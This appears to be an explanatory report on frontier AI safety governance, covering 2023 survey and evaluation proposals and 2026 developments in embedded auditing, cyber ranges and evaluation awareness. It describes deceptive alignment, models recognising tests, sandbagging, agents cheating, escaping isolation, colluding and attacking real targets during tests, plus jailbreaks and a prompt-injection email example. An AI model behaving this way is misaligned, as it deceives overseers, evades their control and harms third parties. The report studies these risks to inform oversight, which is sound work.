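Schuett and colleagues had already suspected in the 2023 paper that vague wording had raised agreement, and they called the result "a feature, not a bug". The survey was mainly meant to help best practices emerge. Others could then work out the details of the popular practices before standards bodies and governments adopted them.

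This is a reasonable answer if the survey is an agenda for further work. But the authors also wrote that officials could use the findings to choose specific provisions, such as a duty to audit powerful systems before deployment. The survey can't support that use, because it had no questions about what an audit should cover, what it might cost, or what should happen if a model failed. A question about whether respondents would accept a three-month delay would have been harder and probably more informative.

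An Unjournal reviewer also objected that the results didn't show that companies needed to improve their risk management, though the reviewer was inclined to agree that they did. The conclusion doesn't follow from the ratings, which measured what people wanted companies to do. The authors had separately looked for public evidence of what companies were doing, and found no sign that they had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. The conclusion rested on that search and didn't depend on the survey.

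*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) later surveyed a broader sample with more specific questions. Its 76 experts included specialists in critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They were asked, among other things, how effective each of 27 measures would be against particular kinds of risk and whether it was technically feasible. Three measures had the most support: reporting incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. More than 60% of experts agreed on each of them in all four areas of risk the study covered.

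Uuk's percentages aren't comparable with GovAI's, because it is easier to agree that a company should do something than that doing it will work. But audits and risk assessments before deployment ranked near the top in both surveys. Because Uuk's experts came from a wider range of fields, this agreement makes it less likely that GovAI's top results were just an effect of whom it asked. Incident reporting ranked even higher in 2024 than in 2023, when it was tenth of 50. Neither study measured whether these measures prevent harm.

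### What companies were doing by 2026

The most systematic comparison of company practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Two of the seven, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, had also answered the 2023 survey.

Testing for dangerous capabilities has become normal at the leading companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already working on it in 2023. By 2026 the graders praised OpenAI for the breadth of its risk assessment, and Anthropic for testing whether models can do research on their own or scheme against their developers, but they gave both companies and Google DeepMind only a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−, with no data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The graders also found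 that xAI had no procedure linking a worrying test result to a decision about deployment, without which testing is not much use.

Companies have moved backwards on pausing. The statement that they should stop development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities received a mean score of 1.6 in 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors might do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms everyone can verify. This matches what the workshop participants had predicted about trading profit for safety.

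Internal risk management has changed less than testing. In 2023 respondents gave a chief risk officer and a board risk committee a mean score of 1.4 each, and an internal audit team 1.3. Three years later the graders were still advising Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. They couldn't tell which body in the company could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risks of its models. These reforms need no new science, so technical difficulty can't explain the delay.

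The survey's respondents were least prescient about internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models, for example to write code, before or without releasing them. The statement that companies should treat this like an external deployment, with a risk assessment first, ranked 45th of 50. The question was optional, and the mean response was 1.0, or "somewhat agree". But in 2026 internal deployment is one of the main worries. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testers who saw only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside a company long before its release, for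 instance by sabotaging the training of its successor.

Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover the risks of internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute's graders advised OpenAI to assess these risks before employees start using a model widely.

### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The survey's one-sentence statement on audits did not specify what auditors may see or publish, and the arguments since then have been about those questions.

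Outside testing had started before the survey. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that began as the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, lists its work in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The list includes GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and the next entry is GPT-4o in August 2024, more than a year after the survey. Assessments then became frequent. METR worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on most of them, and examined several Chinese models without help from their developers. It takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

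These were often tests of a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In early 2026, METR tried something broader, assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in-house. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before answering.

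Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and can use its internal tools. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic explained that it could not make all its safety evidence public, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see the evidence and tell the public what they concluded.

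That is one answer to the 2023 workshop's question about scrutiny without exposure, but METR's first report under the new arrangement showed its drawback. On 5 November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

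An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed an internal Anthropic document from August on terms the reviewers had agreed before the October announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, most likely because the reviewers had seen only that one document, whereas the embedded team had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors. Better access therefore gave METR firmer grounds for its conclusions but made them harder for readers to check. Readers have to trust METR, so its independence from the companies matters more than it did when it only ran tests that others could repeat. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, another of the survey's respondents, said of the Anthropic arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

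OpenAI's version is narrower. Sam Altman had promised on 12 September, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, that outside evaluators would get employee-level access. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and each has a defined task:

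- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

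The assessors get the material their particular task requires. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) set out Apollo's terms in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

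The rule about employees is a serious restriction, because auditors often learn which documents to ask for by talking to staff. But Apollo can still use a conversation as a lead, and the right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the four organisations were credible, but he concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had offered.

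## May 2023: the proposal to test models for extreme risks

All but one of the 51 experts in GovAI's survey agreed that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities. The survey didn't specify which capabilities, or what a company should do if it found one. Thirteen days later, Shevlane and colleagues published a list of nine capabilities and a procedure for acting on test results that covers a new model from planning to public use.

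"Model evaluation for extreme risks" starts its argument with how general-purpose models get their skills. Models pick them up in training instead of having each one programmed, and some surprise the developers. A company could therefore produce a model that is good at deception or weapons design without trying to. Criminals or terrorists could then misuse it. The model could also do harm without a malicious user if training had given it aims its developer didn't intend, which researchers call misalignment.

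Many attempts to govern AI, such as the draft EU AI Act's list of "high-risk" applications, focused on how people used it. Shevlane and colleagues set out to explain how to assess the model as well, because a model that could attack computer networks would be dangerous even if its developer sold it only as a homework helper.

### What makes a risk extreme

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines an extreme risk as one that would be very large even relative to how widely people use the model. This excludes the harm that a product with hundreds of millions of users will do simply because so many people use it. As a guide, the paper gives tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. Severe social or political disruption also counts, such as a war between states, a significant decline in the quality of public debate, or a widespread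 loss of power by the public, governments and other human institutions.

The figures for deaths and damage set a high bar, but the political half of the definition is less precise. Many people would say social media has already damaged public debate, and there is no agreed way to measure such damage. A developer could more easily dispute a claim of extreme risk for a very persuasive model than for one that can help someone make a pathogen.

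Shevlane and colleagues cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Very few tests at the time covered risks on that scale.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" leaves out the risk that a model does an important job badly, because ordinary tests of accuracy already deal with that. It also leaves out what it calls structural risks, because they depend mostly on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, and testing a model reveals little about them.

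### Ability and inclination

The proposal has two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model is able to cause extreme harm. An alignment evaluation measures whether it is inclined to. The authors listed nine capabilities, and said that the list was incomplete:

| Capability | What a model might be able to do |
|--|--|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in software, then work inside a network while evading detection |
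| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what it has to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Talk people into false beliefs or unethical acts |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use influence where many groups compete |
| Weapons acquisition | Give usable instructions for making a biological weapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out a plan with many dependent steps and adapt when something goes wrong |
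| AI development | Build new AI systems, or greatly speed up people who are building dangerous ones |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in public use |
| Self-proliferation | Escape from its developer's computers, earn money and rent servers to run on |

The list includes both abilities that hardly anyone wants in a chatbot, such as explaining how to make a bioweapon, and long-horizon planning, which is much of what customers pay for in an AI agent. A high score on planning is therefore not alarming by itself. Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst cases to involve several capabilities together, and called for research into which combinations are most dangerous. The model doesn't need to have all of them itself, because a user might supply a missing skill, or the model might hire people online or use another AI system.

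Alignment evaluations would look for signs that a model pursues its own long-term goals, seeks power, resists shutdown or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against people. They would also check whether it resists malicious users' attempts to use its dangerous capabilities.

The authors expected this second kind of test to be harder to build, because one success proves that a model can do something, but good behaviour has to hold in every setting the model might encounter. A model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down, for example, is weak evidence of what it would do with a convincing opportunity to prevent it. They suggested testing in as many settings as possible, having AI systems write some of the tests, and setting "honeypots", situations designed to tempt a misaligned model into misbehaving. They also wanted researchers to examine the model's internal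 workings, so that the case for its safety didn't rest on behaviour alone.

### A rule that assumes the worst

Shevlane and colleagues proposed a simple rule that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

The first judgement therefore doesn't require anyone to settle the most uncertain questions, which are whether a terrorist will get hold of the model and whether it has bad goals. The burden then falls on the developer, who needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended. Shevlane (2023) wrote in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a summary on Google DeepMind's website, that the developer would have to show "an unusually high standard of safety".

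It is hard to decide what "enough" means. A test can establish that a model broke into a practice network, but to conclude that the model could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, someone has to explain who would attack what, and why the defences would fail. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" itself notes that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause harm on the scale they want. Two experts could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model is highly dangerous.

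### One model's route through the tests

Under the workflow Shevlane and colleagues proposed, a company that plans to use ten times as much compute to train its chatbot's successor would first test weaker models: the current chatbot and small experimental models built on the way to the new one. If the chatbot could break into a practice network only with an expert's help, but the experimental models needed less help as they got larger, the company would extend this trend to the planned size and use the forecast in a risk assessment.

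"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends that a company delay training if the forecast is worrying enough. The company can then find out where the skill comes from, change the training data or methods, or settle for a smaller model. The paper adds that once regulation has matured, a risky training run might also need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

If the company goes ahead, it repeats the tests regularly during training. If, for example, the half-trained model breaks into the network unaided, the company should pause and consider the same remedies. Its changes have to fix the underlying problem, since a model that has only learned to get a safe-looking score is no safer. Pauses cost money, so the authors advised companies to have other work ready for the idle chips and to avoid promising customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

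The company's own staff then test the finished model, because they know it best and have the deepest access to it. The paper suggests a safety team that is independent of the people building the model and reports to the company's leaders. Outside researchers also study the model, and auditors judge whether it is safe to release. Industry standards or the law could set a minimum time for this work so that a company could not rush its auditors.

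All these results go into a second risk assessment, about deployment. The company may decide against a release or choose a narrower one, with fewer users, no web browsing, shorter chains of actions without human involvement, or closer monitoring of what the model writes. If a model is both very capable and badly aligned, even a restricted release could be too dangerous. "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" also suggests that the same tests might be needed before staff use a model inside the company, for instance to write code. GovAI's respondents had given that idea only lukewarm support, but OpenAI has since adopted something like it, requiring GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it.

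If the imagined model passes with restrictions, the company first releases it to a small group, then widens access as evidence of its safety builds up. It watches how people use the model, collects incident reports and designs new tests based on what users discover. If it later trains the model further or gives it new tools, it tests the model again before launching the update, and repeats the whole process if the update is big enough. The company can tighten the restrictions or withdraw the model at any time. If a release turns out to have been clearly unsafe, an outside audit could examine how the company came to approve it.

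Test results also affect security and reporting. A model that might be dangerous should run on isolated machines with limited network access, and the company should be able to cut it off quickly. Worrying results should go to other developers, outside experts or regulators, who could eventually keep a list of banned training methods. Some results should be in a form that non-specialists can follow, such as a video of the model doing something alarming.

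The workflow is detailed about when to test but vague about how bad a result has to be. "Sufficiently concerning" results should delay or pause training, but the paper sets no threshold scores, and in most of the workflow the company decides for itself. A company could run every test and still release almost any model. Sensible thresholds would have been very hard to set in May 2023 because so few tests existed. The paper did recommend that governments require outside audits and build the tests into regulation, which the white paper took up in July.

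### The tests that existed in May 2023

Some of this work had already begun. According to Shevlane and colleagues, the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its red teamers tested GPT-4's skill in cyberattacks and whether it could buy certain chemicals. OpenAI described this work in the GPT-4 system card, a March 2023 document on the model's risks.

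The Alignment Research Center also used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cited this as an example of how a test can affect people outside the laboratory.

Google DeepMind was testing models for manipulation using a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a particular word. The game is safe and easy to score, but getting someone to say a word is very different from getting them to do something serious, such as betraying their employer.

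Together, these tests addressed four of the nine capabilities: self-proliferation, cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and manipulation. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Alignment Research Center, so they were partly generalising from their own organisations' work.

The access dates for web pages in the paper's references run from 18 March to 26 April 2023, starting four days after GPT-4's release. The authors had already held their online session on the subject in February, so it looks as if the idea came before GPT-4 and much of the writing came after it.

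### What tests can miss

The authors said model evaluation had five limitations but listed six, which may be another sign that they finished the paper quickly. The first was that risk depends on the world as well as the model. A model might later use tools that did not exist when it was tested, or society might cope with it less well than expected. Another was that testers can't look for a danger nobody has thought of, and a very capable model might find routes to its goals that people would never consider.

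Some abilities are also hard to bring out. GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers. Any test before then would have underestimated it. This remains a problem with AI agents, which can work on a task for as long as the tester is willing to pay. The UK's AI Security Institute found that raising the limits testers put on an agent's computing power changed how capable the models appeared, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

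Another limitation was that some skills appear only in larger models, as the Anthropic researchers had shown in 2022, so forecasts from small models are unreliable. The paper also warned of a shortage of outside evaluators. That shortage has since eased. AISI, which the British government established in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Finally, the paper warned that companies might trust good results too much and release risky models.

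### Models that recognise a test

Shevlane and colleagues also warned about "deceptive alignment", in which a model deliberately behaves well when it knows it is being tested. In May 2023 this was mostly a theoretical worry. Researchers have since shown that models can often recognise tests, but that is only part of what deceptive alignment requires.

The early signs that models could recognize tests were anecdotal. In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, searching for a fact in a long text, remarked that someone might have planted it as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2025 Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it was scheming. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that the same model often understood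 exactly what an alignment test was for.

Li and colleagues measured the ability more systematically. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five closed-ended questions about whether it came from a test. The questions that worked best differed between models, so the researchers chose a separate set for each model from a pool of 20. The record's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test:

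$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

where $K$ is the number of questions and $v_k$ is 1 if the answer to question $k$ was "evaluation" and 0 if it was "deployment".

They then calculated how well the scores separated the two groups, using a measure called AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_e > s_d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_e = s_d)$$

Here $s_e$ is the score of a randomly chosen record from a test and $s_d$ is the score of one from real use. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The 12 models in the study scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

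This measures only whether a model can sort records into two groups when asked. A model that can do so may never think about the matter while it is working, and Li and colleagues stated that they had not measured how often models act on such a belief. They also found that the writing style of the model in the real-use records can distort the results, and they partly corrected for it.

Li and colleagues cite other evidence that awareness affects behaviour. In several experiments, researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' behaviour on safety-relevant tasks changed. They also report that Anthropic saw stated awareness of testing rise from 20% to 80% while training Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so anyone who looks for awareness only by reading their reasoning will miss some cases.

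Making tests more realistic should help but is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and who one of the agent's human operators probably was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

All this weakens alignment evaluations much more than capability evaluations. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation, but a model that behaves well may be doing so only because it believes it is being tested. A model that fails a capability test may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The 2023 rule still works fairly well, because under it developers judge a model's danger by its capabilities and assume bad intentions.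 But a developer still needs strong evidence of alignment before releasing a highly dangerous model, and that evidence has become harder to trust.

### What the 2026 cyber tests found

Capability testing has advanced furthest in cybersecurity, the first item in the 2023 table. AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and requires a 32-step attack. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

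That result shows how easily testers can miss an ability. If the model's true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after two attempts had a 49% chance ($0.7^2$) of seeing both fail. The tester might then have concluded that the model couldn't do it, even though an attacker who kept trying could succeed.

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy's builders had not planted a way in, so the models had to find weaknesses the builders didn't know about.

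*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. A model starts on a computer with network access but no account on any of these systems. It has to recover a scrambled form of the password that controls the research systems. AISI gave the models this goal and no other guidance. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments, built their own tools and used some cryptography. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

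According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in the headline presumably refers to the fastest run.

Zorz also listed several caveats. The most serious is that a network configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers facing the outside world, so they skipped part of the attack. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections, which didn't work well in the simulation. The network had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was small and had no cloud services, unlike the networks of most organisations today. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, though this is the right way to apply the 2023 rule, which assumes misuse.

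The missing defenders matter because Shevlane and colleagues included evading detection in cyber-offence. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of evasion tasks, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It had improved much more at breaking in, scoring 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

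In September, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but in December AISI reported that the same model had beaten a hardened network every time. The two may have defined "hardened" differently, AISI's configuration error probably contributed, and AISI may have given the model more time or computing power. A company relying only on Irregular's evaluation would have had a more reassuring picture of the model than AISI's gave.

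Jumps like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure to its successors' complete success make it risky to forecast from earlier models. All-or-nothing scores exaggerate such jumps, though. No model before Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, but in AISI's April comparison it completed 22 steps on average and the next best model completed 16, so counting steps would have given more warning. Shevlane and colleagues had asked for tests with numerical scores and a wide range of difficulty, partly so that testers could see a danger approaching. But models can quickly reach the maximum score on such tests. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

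OpenAI now has a more specific version of the 2023 rule. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said its early tests couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger is following the spirit of the 2023 paper.

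It is harder to say whether the controls are strong enough. Shevlane and colleagues asked for "very strong controls" but didn't give a number. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got through, although OpenAI has other defences, including closer monitoring and stricter refusals for high-risk users.

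### When the testing does harm

Shevlane and colleagues also described four ways evaluation could make things worse, one of which was spreading dangerous knowledge. An attacker may learn from a published result what is possible, and they recalled a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it could work. Test questions about weapons could also serve as training material, as could the prompts and methods that testers use to bring out a hidden ability. Deliberately training a dangerous model to study it resembles the experiments in which virologists make viruses more dangerous.

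Sharing results could also intensify competition, because a company that learns a rival is ahead might cut its own safety work to catch up. The paper suggested that developers share alignment problems promptly but report capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold. The tension remains in 2026, when Anthropic has kept much of METR's evidence about the company's research speed private to avoid helping competitors.

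Tests can also produce models that only look safe. If developers train a model on the test, deliberately or because the questions have leaked onto the internet, its score becomes much less informative. The authors compared this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Keeping some tests secret helps. But even with secret tests, if developers keep rejecting training methods whose models fail, they may gradually favour methods that produce models good at appearing aligned. The rising awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with such selection but doesn't show that it took place.

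"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed harm during the test itself last among the risks of testing. Its everyday example was a model distressing the people it talks to, and its extreme one was a badly run test of self-proliferation in which the model actually spreads. The paper recommended safety protocols "where necessary".

In 2026 this became one of the more pressing hazards. In July AISI reported cheating, a problem missing from the 2023 list of limitations, in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may score well without having the skill, and it may leave the test environment to find a way to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and worked together. Their main aim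 seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

During one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on. By October AISI had tightened the security of its tests and said there was more to do.

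## July 2023: the argument that frontier AI needs its own regulation

The testing procedure that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in May 2023 left most decisions about a model to the company that built it. Six weeks later, Anderljung and colleagues argued in the white paper that companies were unlikely to protect the public well enough on their own and that governments would have to step in. They claimed that the most capable models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to keep people from misusing a model once it is in use, and that these models' abilities soon spread to people no regulator can reach. They concluded that rules for particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would fail to address some of the worst risks, so regulation should begin while a model is still in development.

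### Abilities nobody planned

Like the Anthropic researchers in 2022, Anderljung and colleagues warned that particular skills can improve abruptly as models grow. They pointed to sudden gains in several models on tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Wei, Tay and colleagues had called such abilities "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), meaning that they appear in larger models but not in smaller ones, so nobody can predict them by extending the trend from smaller models.

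By the time the white paper came out, the idea was in dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that researchers were producing the jumps by the way they scored answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$, and the answer has $k$ digits. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

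$$p^k$$

With five digits, as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost no progress and then a leap, even though the number of correct digits rises steadily. Quanta Magazine reported that the three researchers found this gradual pattern in addition problems once they changed the measure. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, that the result might end the worry about unpredictable abilities.

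The "mirage" paper first appeared at the end of April 2023, so Anderljung and colleagues must have written their reply, in an appendix, within about ten weeks. They answered that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as how often a self-driving car crashes or whether a student gets a maths problem right. They added that a smoother measure helps forecasters only if they pick the right one in advance. A maths test, for example, could give partial credit for a number close to the true answer or for a method with only one mistake. These two measures could lead to different forecasts, and nobody knows beforehand which one will track the skill.

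The argument about choosing a measure is the better of the two. Even when only a perfect answer matters, a developer who counts correct digits, or completed steps in a cyberattack, can see a model improving before it succeeds, but may not know how close it is to succeeding.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored partly trained models on multiple-choice exams in three ways, two of which gave credit for being nearly right. On all three measures, the models began to improve only once their error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

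Schaeffer himself then found another reason why specific skills are hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. A model's chance of writing the right answer, out of everything it might write, rose quite predictably with compute. But a multiple-choice test compares that answer only with the other options:

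$$p_{\text{choices}} = \frac{p(\text{right answer})}{\sum_i p(\text{option } i)}$$

Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of one wrong option from 1% to 5%. The model is now more likely to write the right answer, but on a multiple-choice test it picks the wrong one. On one set of science questions, the probability of the right answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of them. Its probability relative to the other available options tracked compute that closely for only about 40%. A good forecast therefore also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

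*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when researchers change the measure, the prompt and the selection of test questions, and if they can find a new mechanism inside the model that explains the ability.

Anderljung and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on sudden jumps in ability. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that developers never explicitly trained a model to have. An ability that grows gradually can still surprise a developer who isn't looking for it, and a general-purpose model has far too many possible uses for anyone to test them all.

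The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model and the first to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, are an example. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026), Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for these skills, which came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" over its previous best model on many tests.

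However, AISI called the model a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Dangerous abilities can arrive as a by-product of ordinary progress, but in this case testers were watching for them. Anthropic discovered the cyber skills before a general release and held the model back partly because of them.

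A model can also gain abilities after its release. Customers may train it further on their own data, connect it to a search engine or build it into a larger program. The white paper compares this to a carpenter, who can do more with better tools. Users also find faults that the developer missed. Years after GPT-3's release, a user discovered an odd string of letters that made it malfunction. A test before release can't cover all of this, so the white paper proposed that developers keep reassessing models in use.

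### Misuse after release

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users had found ways round the refusals well before July 2023. In a "jailbreak", the user words a request so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a harmless-looking email might contain hidden text instructing an AI assistant to send the recipient's private data to the attacker. Anderljung and colleagues called reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved technical problem. They also linked this problem to unexpected abilities, because a developer can't design a safeguard against a skill it doesn't know the model has.

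Refusals have improved a great deal since then. In the tests described above, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. That still leaves room for a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, and the company may notice and ban the user before an attempt succeeds. But the calculation explains why developers rely on monitoring as well as refusals, and why the 2023 claim still holds.

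The white paper also supports an objection to its own conclusion. The same ability can be useful or harmful depending on circumstances that the developer never sees. A model that writes publicity for a company can also write disinformation for a propagandist, and an edited photograph may be art if its subject agreed to it and harassment if not. If harm depends so much on the situation, the people closest to the situation may be better placed to prevent it. Anderljung and Julian Hazell had made a similar point in March, noting that better email filters might stop a phishing attack without any limit on the model.

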